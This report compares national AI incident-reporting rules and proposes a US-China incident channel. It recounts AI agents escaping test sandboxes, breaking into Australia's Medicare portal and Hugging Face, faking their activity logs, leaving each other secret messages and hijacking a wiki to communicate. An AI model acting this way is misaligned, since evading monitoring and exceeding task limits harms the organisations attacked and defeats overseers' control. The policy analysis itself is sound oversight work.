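An incident report helps other companies only if someone shares its contents with them. The Future Society recommends intermediaries like the information sharing and analysis centres in cybersecurity, which collect reports from many companies and circulate them without names. Governments could also clarify competition law, since rival developers may fear that exchanging details of their products looks like collusion.

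Removing a frontier developer's name from a report may not protect the developer very well, because there are only a few such companies and their engineers could often guess which one the report was about. Demand for sharing incident information is still strong. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of making AI more secure. They ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance, after a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI.

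### What public databases can and cannot show

When companies do not report, governments can consult public databases. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and human editors review them. The OECD's monitor automatically searches reputable news outlets and classifies what it finds. The OECD has planned to accept submissions from the public too, which would let it test the common reporting framework in practice.

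These collections help show which kinds of harm recur, and any government can read them without another's permission. But a case usually has to reach the press or a volunteer before it is included, so neither database could realistically have listed the Medicare break-in before the Prime Minister announced it. They are also likely to omit near misses that only the developer saw and harm in places with few journalists.

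Even when a database includes an incident, the entry usually lacks the technical information needed to explain it. Wei and Heim attribute this partly to a lack of support from industry and government, since most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* describes databases that depend mainly on citizen reports, volunteer data entry and unsteady donations.

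### GovAI's recommendations and the objections

The September 2026 brief by GovAI makes seven recommendations for frontier AI:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of attributing actions to AI agents.
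5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by trying out safe harbours.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

GovAI uses the Hugging Face incident to show why current rules are too weak. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, and the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

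The recommendation on near misses is the most contentious. If near misses were 300 times as common as harmful events, an authority that now receives ten reports a year could receive 3,000. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants staff and procedures to grow along with reporting duties. Reporting would also burden small developers more, since reviewing what agents had done was expensive even for OpenAI.

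Including tests raises a similar problem. Red-teaming is meant to make models misbehave, so requiring a report every time it succeeds would make little sense. Lawmakers could instead require a report when a model under test affects systems or people outside the test. That would cover the Medicare break-in and the visa applications but leave out the thousands of failures that stay inside a laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs, which suggests that the number would be manageable for a single testing body, though the large developers run far more tests.

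GovAI proposes a safe harbour to address companies' fear of punishment. Combined with a duty to report near misses, it would let the authority penalise companies that stay silent and be more lenient with those that come forward early. The usual compromise leaves near misses to voluntary channels, which depends on developers choosing to report their own embarrassing failures. The events of 2026 give some reason to doubt that they always would. Anthropic disclosed its models' unintended actions itself, but Google told the public about the Gemini test only after a newspaper had asked.

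### A sample report

The table below shows a report of an invented incident. Tern & Vale, a pharmacy chain in New Zealand, runs a chatbot built on a model from Larkfield AI, a Canadian developer. After an update, the chatbot tells customers to take too much paracetamol. The table includes the seven mandatory OECD criteria, some of the optional ones, and two fields from the template by Sidhu and colleagues. The last column shows what an authority in a third country, such as Ireland, would need in order to protect its public.

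| Field | Sample entry | OECD framework | Needed abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Pharmacy chatbot gave double doses of paracetamol | Mandatory | Helpful |
| Description | At least 14 customers received wrong advice; one went to hospital and recovered | Mandatory | Yes |
| Link to the AI system | Direct cause: wrong output | Mandatory | Yes |
| Submitter | Name, role and email of Tern & Vale's safety manager | Mandatory | No; the New Zealand contact point is enough |
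| Supporting material | 14 chat transcripts | Mandatory | No; one example without personal details is enough |
| Severity | Serious incident | Mandatory | Yes, to decide how urgently to act |
| Harm type | Physical | Mandatory | Yes |
| Date of first known occurrence | 6 October 2026 (estimated) | Optional | Yes, to know which records to search |
| Country | New Zealand | Optional | Yes |
| System and version | Tern Assistant 2.1, built on Larkfield 4, October update | Optional | Yes |
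| Developer and deployer | Larkfield AI; Tern & Vale | Optional | Yes |
| Business function | Customer service | Optional | No |
| Action taken | Chatbot switched off on 9 October; developer informed | Optional | Yes |
| Steps to reproduce | Ask about paracetamol and ibuprofen in one message | Optional | Yes, to test chatbots at home |
| Detection date | 9 October 2026 (known) | Not included | Helpful |
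| Report status | Initial; cause not confirmed | Not included | Yes |

Tern & Vale could leave every optional field blank and still satisfy the OECD framework. The Irish authority would then learn that a pharmacy chatbot somewhere had given dangerous advice, but might not learn which model was responsible or whether Irish pharmacies used it. Governments that want to exchange reports should make the date, country, system and companies mandatory, and accept "unknown" as an answer.

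Canada would need more detail than Ireland because the developer is based there. Its officials would want the exact times of the 14 conversations so that Larkfield could find them in its logs, and perhaps the full transcripts. If the incident had involved an attack instead of a mistake, New Zealand would also have to think harder about sharing the steps to reproduce it, because they would be as useful to an attacker as to a regulator. The version Ireland needs for this incident contains no customer names and no transcripts beyond the one example, and an official could send it on the day the pharmacy reported.

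## National reporting rules compared, and where their reports fail to match

Whether a company must report an AI incident depends on where it operates and what went wrong. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. Three American states have since passed reporting laws, and the White House has begun to design a federal process. Most other governments still rely on cybersecurity and financial rules written for other purposes.

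### The European Union

The AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents, and they apply to different companies. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that these providers must notify national market surveillance authorities, the offices that police product safety.

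Under Article 73, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report any other serious incident. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), these periods start once the provider knows of a possible incident and has found a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The first report may be incomplete.

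The other harms that count are serious harm to someone's health, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has broadly criticised. A provider whose software wipes a company's customer records would have to decide for itself whether the damage to property was "serious". The European Commission published draft guidance on such questions in September 2025.

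Few companies are likely to file a report under Article 73 before December 2027, because it applies only to providers of high-risk systems and the EU has postponed their obligations until then.

The postponement did not affect Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the EU AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

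The general-purpose AI code of practice sets deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. Developers that sign the code agree to the same limits of two, ten and 15 days for the same kinds of harm. They also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), within five days. Signing is voluntary, and a developer that has not signed can try to show another way that it reported without undue delay.

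The Commission has published a reporting template for these models and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That assurance may ease the concerns of a company's lawyers a little, but the office that receives the report can also seek a fine.

The Act's definition of a serious incident fits the most capable models poorly. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence, neither of which the definition mentions, among the risks that providers of these models must address. A provider must therefore manage the risk that its model escapes and carries out a cyberattack, but may not have to report the escape unless it leads to one of the harms listed in the definition. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity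 breaches among serious incidents, but they are not binding.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that only very large training runs reach. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
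- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour

To count as a "catastrophic risk", a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

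The developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. That authority can be the local police, so the state office might not be the first to hear of the most urgent cases.

The report can be very short. The reporting section of the law, which CounselStack reproduces, requires the form to include four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer could comply without naming the model, which is the first thing a foreign regulator would need to know.

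Late amendments to the bill limited some categories to events that actually result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, and Illinois's is essentially the same, so the shorter deadline will produce faster reports but not more of them. Fischer and Presta wrote that, as of late November, no AI breakout had clearly met the definition.

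California's choices will therefore affect more than one state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later laws to use. The report urges California to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. SB 53 will not produce that evidence if developers never have to file anything.

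### The federal process

In October 2026, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. It is looking at a wide range of events, including breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (in which a user gets a model to break its safety rules). The instruction is not a statute and sets no deadline in days. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, is designing the process.

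The day after Michael's appointment, the federal agencies NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology), NSA (National Security Agency) and CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published voluntary guidance that is narrower but more precise. They define a control incident as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take, where those actions compromise the limits its operator had set or the operator's ability to oversee it. According to Hoefer, the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

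The guidance distinguishes control incidents, where the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both. If an outsider uses hidden instructions to trick an agent into misbehaving, the event does not count as a control incident, because the agent did not misbehave on its own.

The agencies also define a control near miss, an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Their definition of a control incident describes what happened in the summer of 2026 much more closely than California's or the EU's definitions do, but of the three, only the agencies' guidance is voluntary.

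### China

China's rules for AI services are mainly about content. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The provider must also report users who use the service for illegal activities. The 2023 rules on deep synthesis, China's legal term for the technology behind deepfakes, contain similar duties and require providers to report to the cyberspace authorities when someone uses their service to spread false information. These rules require prompt action but do not set a deadline in hours.

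A chatbot that writes a banned political text would therefore clearly fall under the AI rules, while an agent that breaks into a hospital's database would fit better under the cybersecurity rules. The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures, which took effect in November 2025, apply whether the attacker was a person or an AI agent. If an incident reaches the second-lowest of four severity levels, operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report it. Other network operators have four hours and report to the provincial cyberspace authority.

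China's national emergency response plan, revised in 2025, lists AI safety among the risks that the authorities must prepare for. It contains instructions for officials on preparation and response but no separate reporting deadline for AI developers.

Chinese and Western experts seem to agree in general terms on what an AI incident is. The World Internet Conference report, whose writing group came largely from Beijing institutions, defines it in nearly the same words as the OECD does. But Chinese and Western laws differ in what they require companies to report.

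### States that use older channels

Most other states have no incident reporting law written for general-purpose AI. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, three-quarters of the binding instruments that affect such AI do not define it. The duty to report usually falls on companies that an older law already covers, such as banks or online platforms, rather than on the developer. This may change, as Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in the sample.

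In India, the cybersecurity agency CERT-In issued directions in 2022 that require companies and government bodies to report listed incidents to it within six hours of noticing them or being told about them. The list includes unauthorised access to computer systems and attacks on AI systems. In South Korea, banks report intrusions into their electronic systems, and serious failures of those systems, to the financial authorities, even if an AI model was the cause.

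### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (little effect before December 2027) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider of the system | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Provider of the model | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
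| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | Large frontier developer | 72 hours | State government |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially the same as California | Frontier developer | 72 hours | State government |
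| US task force | Incidents involving a developer's models | AI developer | Immediately; no legal deadline | Federal officials; process still in design |
| US agency guidance | Control incident or near miss | AI developer, voluntarily | None | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| China, generative AI and deep synthesis rules | Illegal content or illegal use | Provider of the service | Promptly | Cyberspace and other authorities |
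| China, cybersecurity measures | Incident above a severity threshold | Operator of the affected network | 1 or 4 hours | Provincial cyberspace authority for most operators |
| India, CERT-In directions | Listed cyber incidents | Company or public body that notices | 6 hours | CERT-In |
| South Korea, financial rules | Intrusion or serious failure in electronic finance | Financial firm | Without delay | Financial authorities |

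The cybersecurity rules require reports within hours, instead of the days that the AI rules allow. They place the duty to report on the organisation whose computers were damaged, while the AI laws place it on the company whose model did the damage. A country with only cybersecurity rules can learn of an AI break-in quickly, but only if the victim notices it.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had documented the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August 2026. Neither California's 15-day reporting deadline nor the 72-hour deadline would have applied, because the break-in hurt nobody. If the 15-day deadline had applied, a report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. Under the 72-hour deadline, it would have been due by 15 August.

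The EU's rules are less clear. If the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, OpenAI's report to the AI Office was due by 17 August. OpenAI could object that the portal was in Australia and that it never intended to release the model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

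The American agencies' guidance would have fitted the break-in well, because the agent did something nobody had told it to do and went beyond the limits of its task. But the guidance came out in October, after the break-in, and even now reporting would be voluntary for OpenAI.

India's rule, by contrast, would have applied to the portal's operator. If Services Australia had been an Indian agency, it would have had to tell the cybersecurity authorities within six hours of its staff opening OpenAI's email, which they did at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September. Services Australia actually told the Australian Signals Directorate the following Tuesday. The rule would have saved about four days at that step, but it would not have shortened the 12 weeks in which the agency did not know anything had happened.

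### Hugging Face

OpenAI told the EU AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, but California did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

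The harm threshold explains most of this. The attack did not kill or injure anyone, and property damage counts only as part of a catastrophic risk, where it must exceed $1 billion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason: the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The text of the law is narrower than that. The exclusion appears only in the clause on deception, and it covers only tests designed to bring out deception. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. METR, which investigated the attack, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs and left each other secret messages. A lawyer could argue that this fits the clause, because the agents deceived their developer to get around its monitoring, outside any test of deception. The lawyer would still have to show that the deception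 demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which is hard to prove after an attack that hurt nobody. METR published its findings 16 days after the hearing, so Snow could not have drawn on the published report.

California's officials had to learn about the attack from OpenAI's public statements. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Two weeks later, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's attorney general has since used his general powers to seek information that the reporting law did not provide. His subpoena covers a series of incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

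OpenAI reported the attack, but lawyers disagree over whether the EU AI Act required it to. Fischer and Presta point out that the attack arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

On 31 July, two days before the EU AI Office's enforcement powers began, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The office then judged the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, says the requests concern the Hugging Face attack and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised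 access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

The AI Office can ask such questions without first settling what counts as a serious incident. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that under Article 91 of the Act the office can demand documents from any provider of a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that withholds them or gives misleading answers. If the documents are not enough, the office can evaluate the model. The EU got further than California mainly because its regulator can ask for information that no incident rule required the company to send.

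*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the office could move from investigation to formal proceedings in December or January. The companies would face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A third OpenAI case shows the weakness of a deadline that doesn't specify a length of time. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission would not say when the company filed. OpenAI's leadership knew of the episode weeks before the company spoke publicly about it. Without the filing date, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can judge whether the delay was undue.

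### A theft of model weights

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model from its developer's servers, and the developer discovers the theft at 9 am on Monday 8 February 2027. As far as anyone knows, the thieves have not used the model and nobody has been hurt. The stolen copy could still be dangerous, because the thieves can remove its safeguards and run it wherever they like.

California, New York and Illinois would not require a report, because their shared definition covers the theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. The thieves might have the model for months before that happens.

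Under the EU's code of practice, a signatory would have to report the theft to the AI Office by Saturday 13 February. A developer that has not signed could argue that the theft falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, because copying a file may not be "serious harm to property" when the owner still has the original.

The Asian cybersecurity rules would require the quickest reports. A developer in India would have until 3 pm on the Monday to tell CERT-In, and one in China would have until 1 pm to tell the provincial authority if the theft reached the severity threshold. Both rules apply in the same way whether the stolen file is an AI model or a customer list.

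In Washington, the theft would be a cybersecurity incident, not a control incident, because people stole the model and it did not misbehave. The task force's instruction to disclose breaches would presumably cover the theft, but what the developer would have to send, and to whom, depends on the process Michael is designing.

The next table shows the results for all three events, assuming that each regime covered the company or victim concerned and that the 2027 laws were already in force.

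| Regime | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Theft of weights, no injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 and code | Disputed; if covered, OpenAI to the AI Office by 17 August | Duty disputed; OpenAI reported to the AI Office | Signatory to the AI Office by 13 February |
| California | No report | No report, according to state officials | No report |
| New York and Illinois | No report | No report | No report |
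| US task force | OpenAI to federal officials, immediately | OpenAI to federal officials, immediately | Developer to federal officials, immediately |
| US agency guidance | Voluntary report of a control incident | Voluntary report of a control incident | Not a control incident |
| China, cybersecurity measures | Portal's operator, within 1 or 4 hours if severe enough | Hugging Face, within 1 or 4 hours if severe enough | Developer, by 10 am or 1 pm if severe enough |
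| India | Portal's operator to CERT-In within 6 hours | Hugging Face to CERT-In within 6 hours | Developer to CERT-In by 3 pm |

The table omits Article 73 because none of the events involved a high-risk system, and South Korea's financial rules because none involved a financial firm.

### What a common form could match

A common form could cover the basic facts of an incident fairly easily. Authorities already ask for some version of what happened and when, and most could add fields without new legislation. California's statute, for example, lists what the reporting form must include and does not forbid the state from asking for more. Useful additions would be the date of discovery, the developer, the model and its version, the country where the harm occurred, and the developer's response. California already asks whether the incident happened during internal use, and other authorities could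 do the same.

The legal label is harder to match and probably not worth the effort. An EU "serious incident" and a Californian "critical safety incident" only partly overlap. The sender could state which rule prompted the report, and the receiving authority could classify the same facts under its own law.

A reporting form cannot help when the law requires no report. The Hugging Face attack was below California's harm threshold, so the state received no report it could have sent to Brussels. Small harms that add up can also go unreported. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act, which found that neither has a way to combine related incidents that are individually below the threshold. If a model gives mildly harmful advice to 10,000 people in each of six countries, every government might correctly conclude that it has nothing to report.

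The same comparison also found no duty to report near misses in either law. A foreign counterpart would hear from California only about those that fall under the clause on deception. The American agencies' channel accepts many kinds of near misses, but companies can leave them out, so a partner government could not tell whether a month without reports meant that none had occurred or that no one had reported them.

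Governments also differ over models that a developer uses or tests only inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries assess possible harms rather than report incidents. The American guidance was written for training and evaluation. In the EU, it is still unclear how far the Act covers models inside the company, and the first formal cases may settle this. The agents in the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents were all in training or under test, so this difference matters more than it might have seemed when legislators drafted these laws.

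Governments could also recognise each other's reports instead of agreeing on a form. SB 53 lets California accept a report made under a federal rule if the federal requirements are equivalent to the state's or stricter. The developer must then comply with the federal rule but need not report to California separately. The law has no such provision for foreign rules. If it did, California could probably accept reports under the EU's code for many incidents, because the code covers more events. The EU would have less reason to accept California's reports. For example, a theft of model weights could be reported to the AI Office within five days but might not be reported to California at all.

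## Channels that carry incident warnings from one government to another

An authority that learns of an AI incident with effects abroad has to find someone in the other government to tell. Diplomats, police and intelligence officers regularly talk to their foreign counterparts, so a determined official can usually get a message through. A channel saves time because the two governments agree beforehand who contacts whom, about which events and in what form. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but by early December they had published almost nothing about how it would work.

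### The parts of a channel

Each government first names a contact point. Its staff must be on duty at night, because 2 pm in Washington is 3 am in Beijing in winter. They must also be able to reach both a technician who understands the message and an official who can act on it. OpenAI sent its Medicare email to a public inbox that connected it to neither kind of person.

The two sides then agree on how serious an event must be to require a warning. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy paper, suggests three triggers: death or serious harm to more than one person, losses of more than $200,000, or a serious breach of critical infrastructure or its disruption for over an hour. The financial threshold is very low. California's law counts property damage only above $1 billion, and a shop's chatbot that hands out wrong refunds could cost $200,000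 in a weekend. Contact points that receive such cases every week may handle a serious one less carefully.

With an agreed message format, a duty officer can fill in a form instead of composing a diplomatic letter, and translators can prepare the standard phrases in advance. The same paper recommends that the message include a model card (the developer's standard description of a model), the nature of the failure, whether the developer has contained it, its impact, and what will happen next. A warning should probably also include a request for specific action, because a water company that hears of a rogue agent needs to know what to check.

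A government that receives a warning has to be sure it is genuine. A forged alert could persuade it to shut down its own power grid, or to blame a rival for something that never happened. Because software can now clone an official's voice, a phone call alone is weak evidence that a warning is genuine. The duty officer who receives the warning can check its digital signature, then call the sender back on a number the two governments exchanged earlier.

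Two time limits are useful for the recipient, one of minutes for acknowledging a message and one of hours for a proper answer. The sender also needs a limit, which the policy paper proposes setting at 48 hours from the incident. In the Medicare case, that deadline would have passed more than seven weeks before OpenAI documented the break-in.

Regular test messages let governments find out, before an emergency, that a phone number no longer works or an official has retired. They also give the staff on each side a chance to get used to each other beforehand.

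After acknowledging a real alert, the receiving government finds out whether anyone in its country uses the affected system, warns those who do, and tells the sender what it found. Governments can easily neglect this work because it happens within their own borders.

### What the United States and China agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and their trade negotiators led a first round of talks in September. Before the talks, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first dialogue on AI between the two countries under the Trump administration. According to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, for eight hours on 20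 September at a bank's headquarters in New York.

Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that Bessent spoke afterwards of an emergency line and named runaway AI agents among the main risks. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also notes that American officials announced the plan before the two presidents met in Washington later that week.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate statements the two governments published after the summit. The statements match almost word for word, with two differences. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI" in both places. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council expected it "in November 2026".

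The difference in names could cause trouble, though the difference in dates hardly matters. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not confirm this. The Trump administration uses the phrase for AI in general, but a Chinese official could reasonably take an "SI incident" to mean only an accident with the most advanced models. If a cheap, older model then failed in a hundred hospitals, the two sides might disagree about whether the channel covered it.

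The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That could leave a gap in cases where a military uses AI. Huxiu describes such a case, reported by CNN, from spring 2026, during the US-Iran conflict. An analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off to support a boarding before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

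The Pentagon declined to comment on CNN's story, and China's Foreign Ministry said it did not know of the matter. Huxiu suggests that the episode led to the channel, because CNN published the story two days before the New York talks. Neither government has linked the two, and the timing is weak evidence because the talks had been in preparation since the summer. The case is still a good test of the channel's scope, because it was a near miss between an American AI system and a Chinese ship, and the Pentagon seems very unlikely to volunteer such an incident to Beijing.

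### Bessent's account and the missing details

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. China's public summary listed none of these subjects.

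A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public documents still did not say who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. A government that received a warning would therefore have no published duty to reply. Secrecy may explain part of this, since governments have little reason to publish duty officers' contact details. But a threshold known only to diplomats would not work, because CAISI and American developers need it to decide which events to report to the State Department or the Treasury.

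Chinese negotiators seem to have considered similar questions. In early October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that someone involved in the talks had said time was very short in September and the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. Its post, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists what they would need to settle: common grades of risk, which events require notification, how soon, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to notify the other. Huxiu also describes a dispute over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and writes that China does not want the other side to set the threshold alone.

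### Did the November exchange take place?

It is uncertain whether the United States and China have a channel for AI incident warnings. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and discussed AI. Trump told NBC afterwards that both sides thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He mentioned no contact points or thresholds.

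Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue or the opening of the channel by early December. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. Officials may have met quietly, or they may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange.

The trade side moved faster and more openly. The new US-China Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced it. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a consultant interviewed at the summit, said farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip exports. An incident channel ought to be among the easier parts of AI to agree on, since it requires neither country to restrain its companies. Yet two months passed without any published detail, perhaps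 because the channel was a low priority or because the threshold was as hard to agree on as the Chinese accounts suggest.

### The IAPS proposal

Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had designed such a channel before the September agreement. They published their provisional recommendations, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, after the May summit. They argue that existing lines between Washington and Beijing are inadequate in speed, expertise, procedure and resilience.

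The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and an AI agent can do a great deal of damage in that time. The people who answer such lines know how to discuss a warship but probably not how to judge a report of stolen model weights. AI incidents are also so new that the two governments have no common procedure for handling them.

Such channels have a poor record of staying in use during political crises. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island in 2001. China left the defence link dormant when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. It did not formally suspend the link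 either time, but it cancelled several related military talks after the Pelosi visit.

Karson and Koh conclude that civilian agencies should run the AI channel, because a political quarrel is more likely to disrupt military contacts. Their examples only partly support this. The hotline that failed in 1999 and 2001 connects the leaders of the United States and China, so it failed despite civilian control. Karson and Koh also concede that no channel between the two countries is immune to political shocks. In 1999 and 2001 Chinese leaders were angry about something the United States had just done. They would be angry again if an American AI agent damaged a Chinese hospital, which is when the channel would be most needed.

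Routine use may be the better safeguard. Under the proposal, the two sides would regularly exchange non-urgent information, which keeps the equipment and the relationships working. Ignoring a message is also more noticeable on a line used every week than on one that has been silent for a year.

The other recommendations keep the commitment small. Only the United States and China would join the channel, because they lead in frontier AI and each extra party would bring its own agenda. The channel would be voluntary and would carry only technical facts about an incident. Governments would not use it to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy. It would cover shared risks, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by criminals, and accidental harm across a border. If one state had clearly attacked the other, they would deal with that outside the channel.

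A three-tier framework would determine when the governments use the channel and how it operates at each tier. The lowest tier could cover weekly exchanges, the middle tier could cover prompt warnings about contained incidents, and the top tier could cover emergencies still in progress. Each tier could have its own time limit.

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department, which already runs a centre for nuclear risk notifications, handle the American end of the channel, with CAISI supplying technical knowledge. They suggest that the Foreign Ministry handle the Chinese end, working with the Cyberspace Administration. The Cyberspace Administration could also lead, since it has technical staff and is close to the political leadership.

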